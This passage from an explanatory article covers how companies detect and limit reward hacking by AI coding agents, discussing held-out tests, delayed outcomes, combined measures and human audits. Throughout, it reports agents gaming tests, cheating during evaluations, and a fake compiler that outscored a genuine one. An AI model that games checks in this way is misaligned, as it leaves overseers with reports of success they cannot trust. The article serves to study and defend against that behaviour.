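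Closing specific loopholes may have fewer drawbacks. In Thaman's benchmark, this cut the share of runs with shortcuts from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. Showing agents more tests is less reliable. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for a database program fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points.

Someone also has to write the held-out tests and make sure they don't reject good solutions. If a company repeatedly uses these tests to choose between versions of a model, the tests become a target too.

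#### Delayed outcomes

A company could wait to see whether an issue stays closed or the code needs repair. This would expose many premature claims of success, but it would also slow feedback. If Cursor released a version every five hours and waited 30 days for each outcome, it would be training on data from a model 144 versions old. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older model's data is more likely to push a behaviour too far. Delayed outcomes therefore seem better suited to checking a model than to updating it several times a day.

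#### Several measures at once

Combining measures helps most when they fail in different ways. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied selection with tests that a model had written from a false premise, and found that adding more such tests didn't consistently reduce wrong choices. For example, an agent that treats New York as always five hours behind UTC could write 20 tests for winter invoices, and none would catch that the difference is four hours in summer.

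Someone also has to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Combining them into one reward settles this in advance, but OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that adding a signal can weaken the influence of a useful existing one.

#### Audits by people

Checking for gaming can greatly change a result. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

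Such audits take time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation of about 1,000 runs, in which software and people flag suspicious runs and several reviewers check them. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Language models can do some of this work, but the ones Zhong and colleagues tried as monitors caught only 42–65% of the gaming in SWE-bench tasks.

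An audit also has to be able to stop a release. OpenAI's testers had noticed a problem with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. It has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good.

### When an imperfect target still helps

These failures don't show that companies should stop optimising for imperfect measures. Every available measure of help is imperfect, and Hou's model improved somewhat even when the checker looked only at format. Wang and colleagues got useful results from critics trained on code survival, although the critics' predictions were only moderately accurate. On the SWE-bench tasks where the choice among eight attempts could affect the outcome, using the critic's scores to choose beat choosing at random by 15.9 percentage points.

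According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimising for a proxy should improve the real goal at first and harm it only after the two stop moving together. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that raising the score remains useful if extremely high scores come mostly from extremely good work, but becomes useless or harmful if they come mostly from large errors in the measure. The fake compiler is an example of such an error, since it far outscored the genuine one but could not compile anything new.

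A company therefore needs at least one measure that it doesn't use for training, selection or bonuses. It can keep pursuing the target while both measures improve, and investigate if only the target improves. For a coding agent, the company might target pull requests merged within a week, and have maintainers test a random sample of those fixes by hand a month later. A small sample would reveal a large gap between the two measures, but detecting a gap of a few percentage points could take hundreds or even thousands of fixes.
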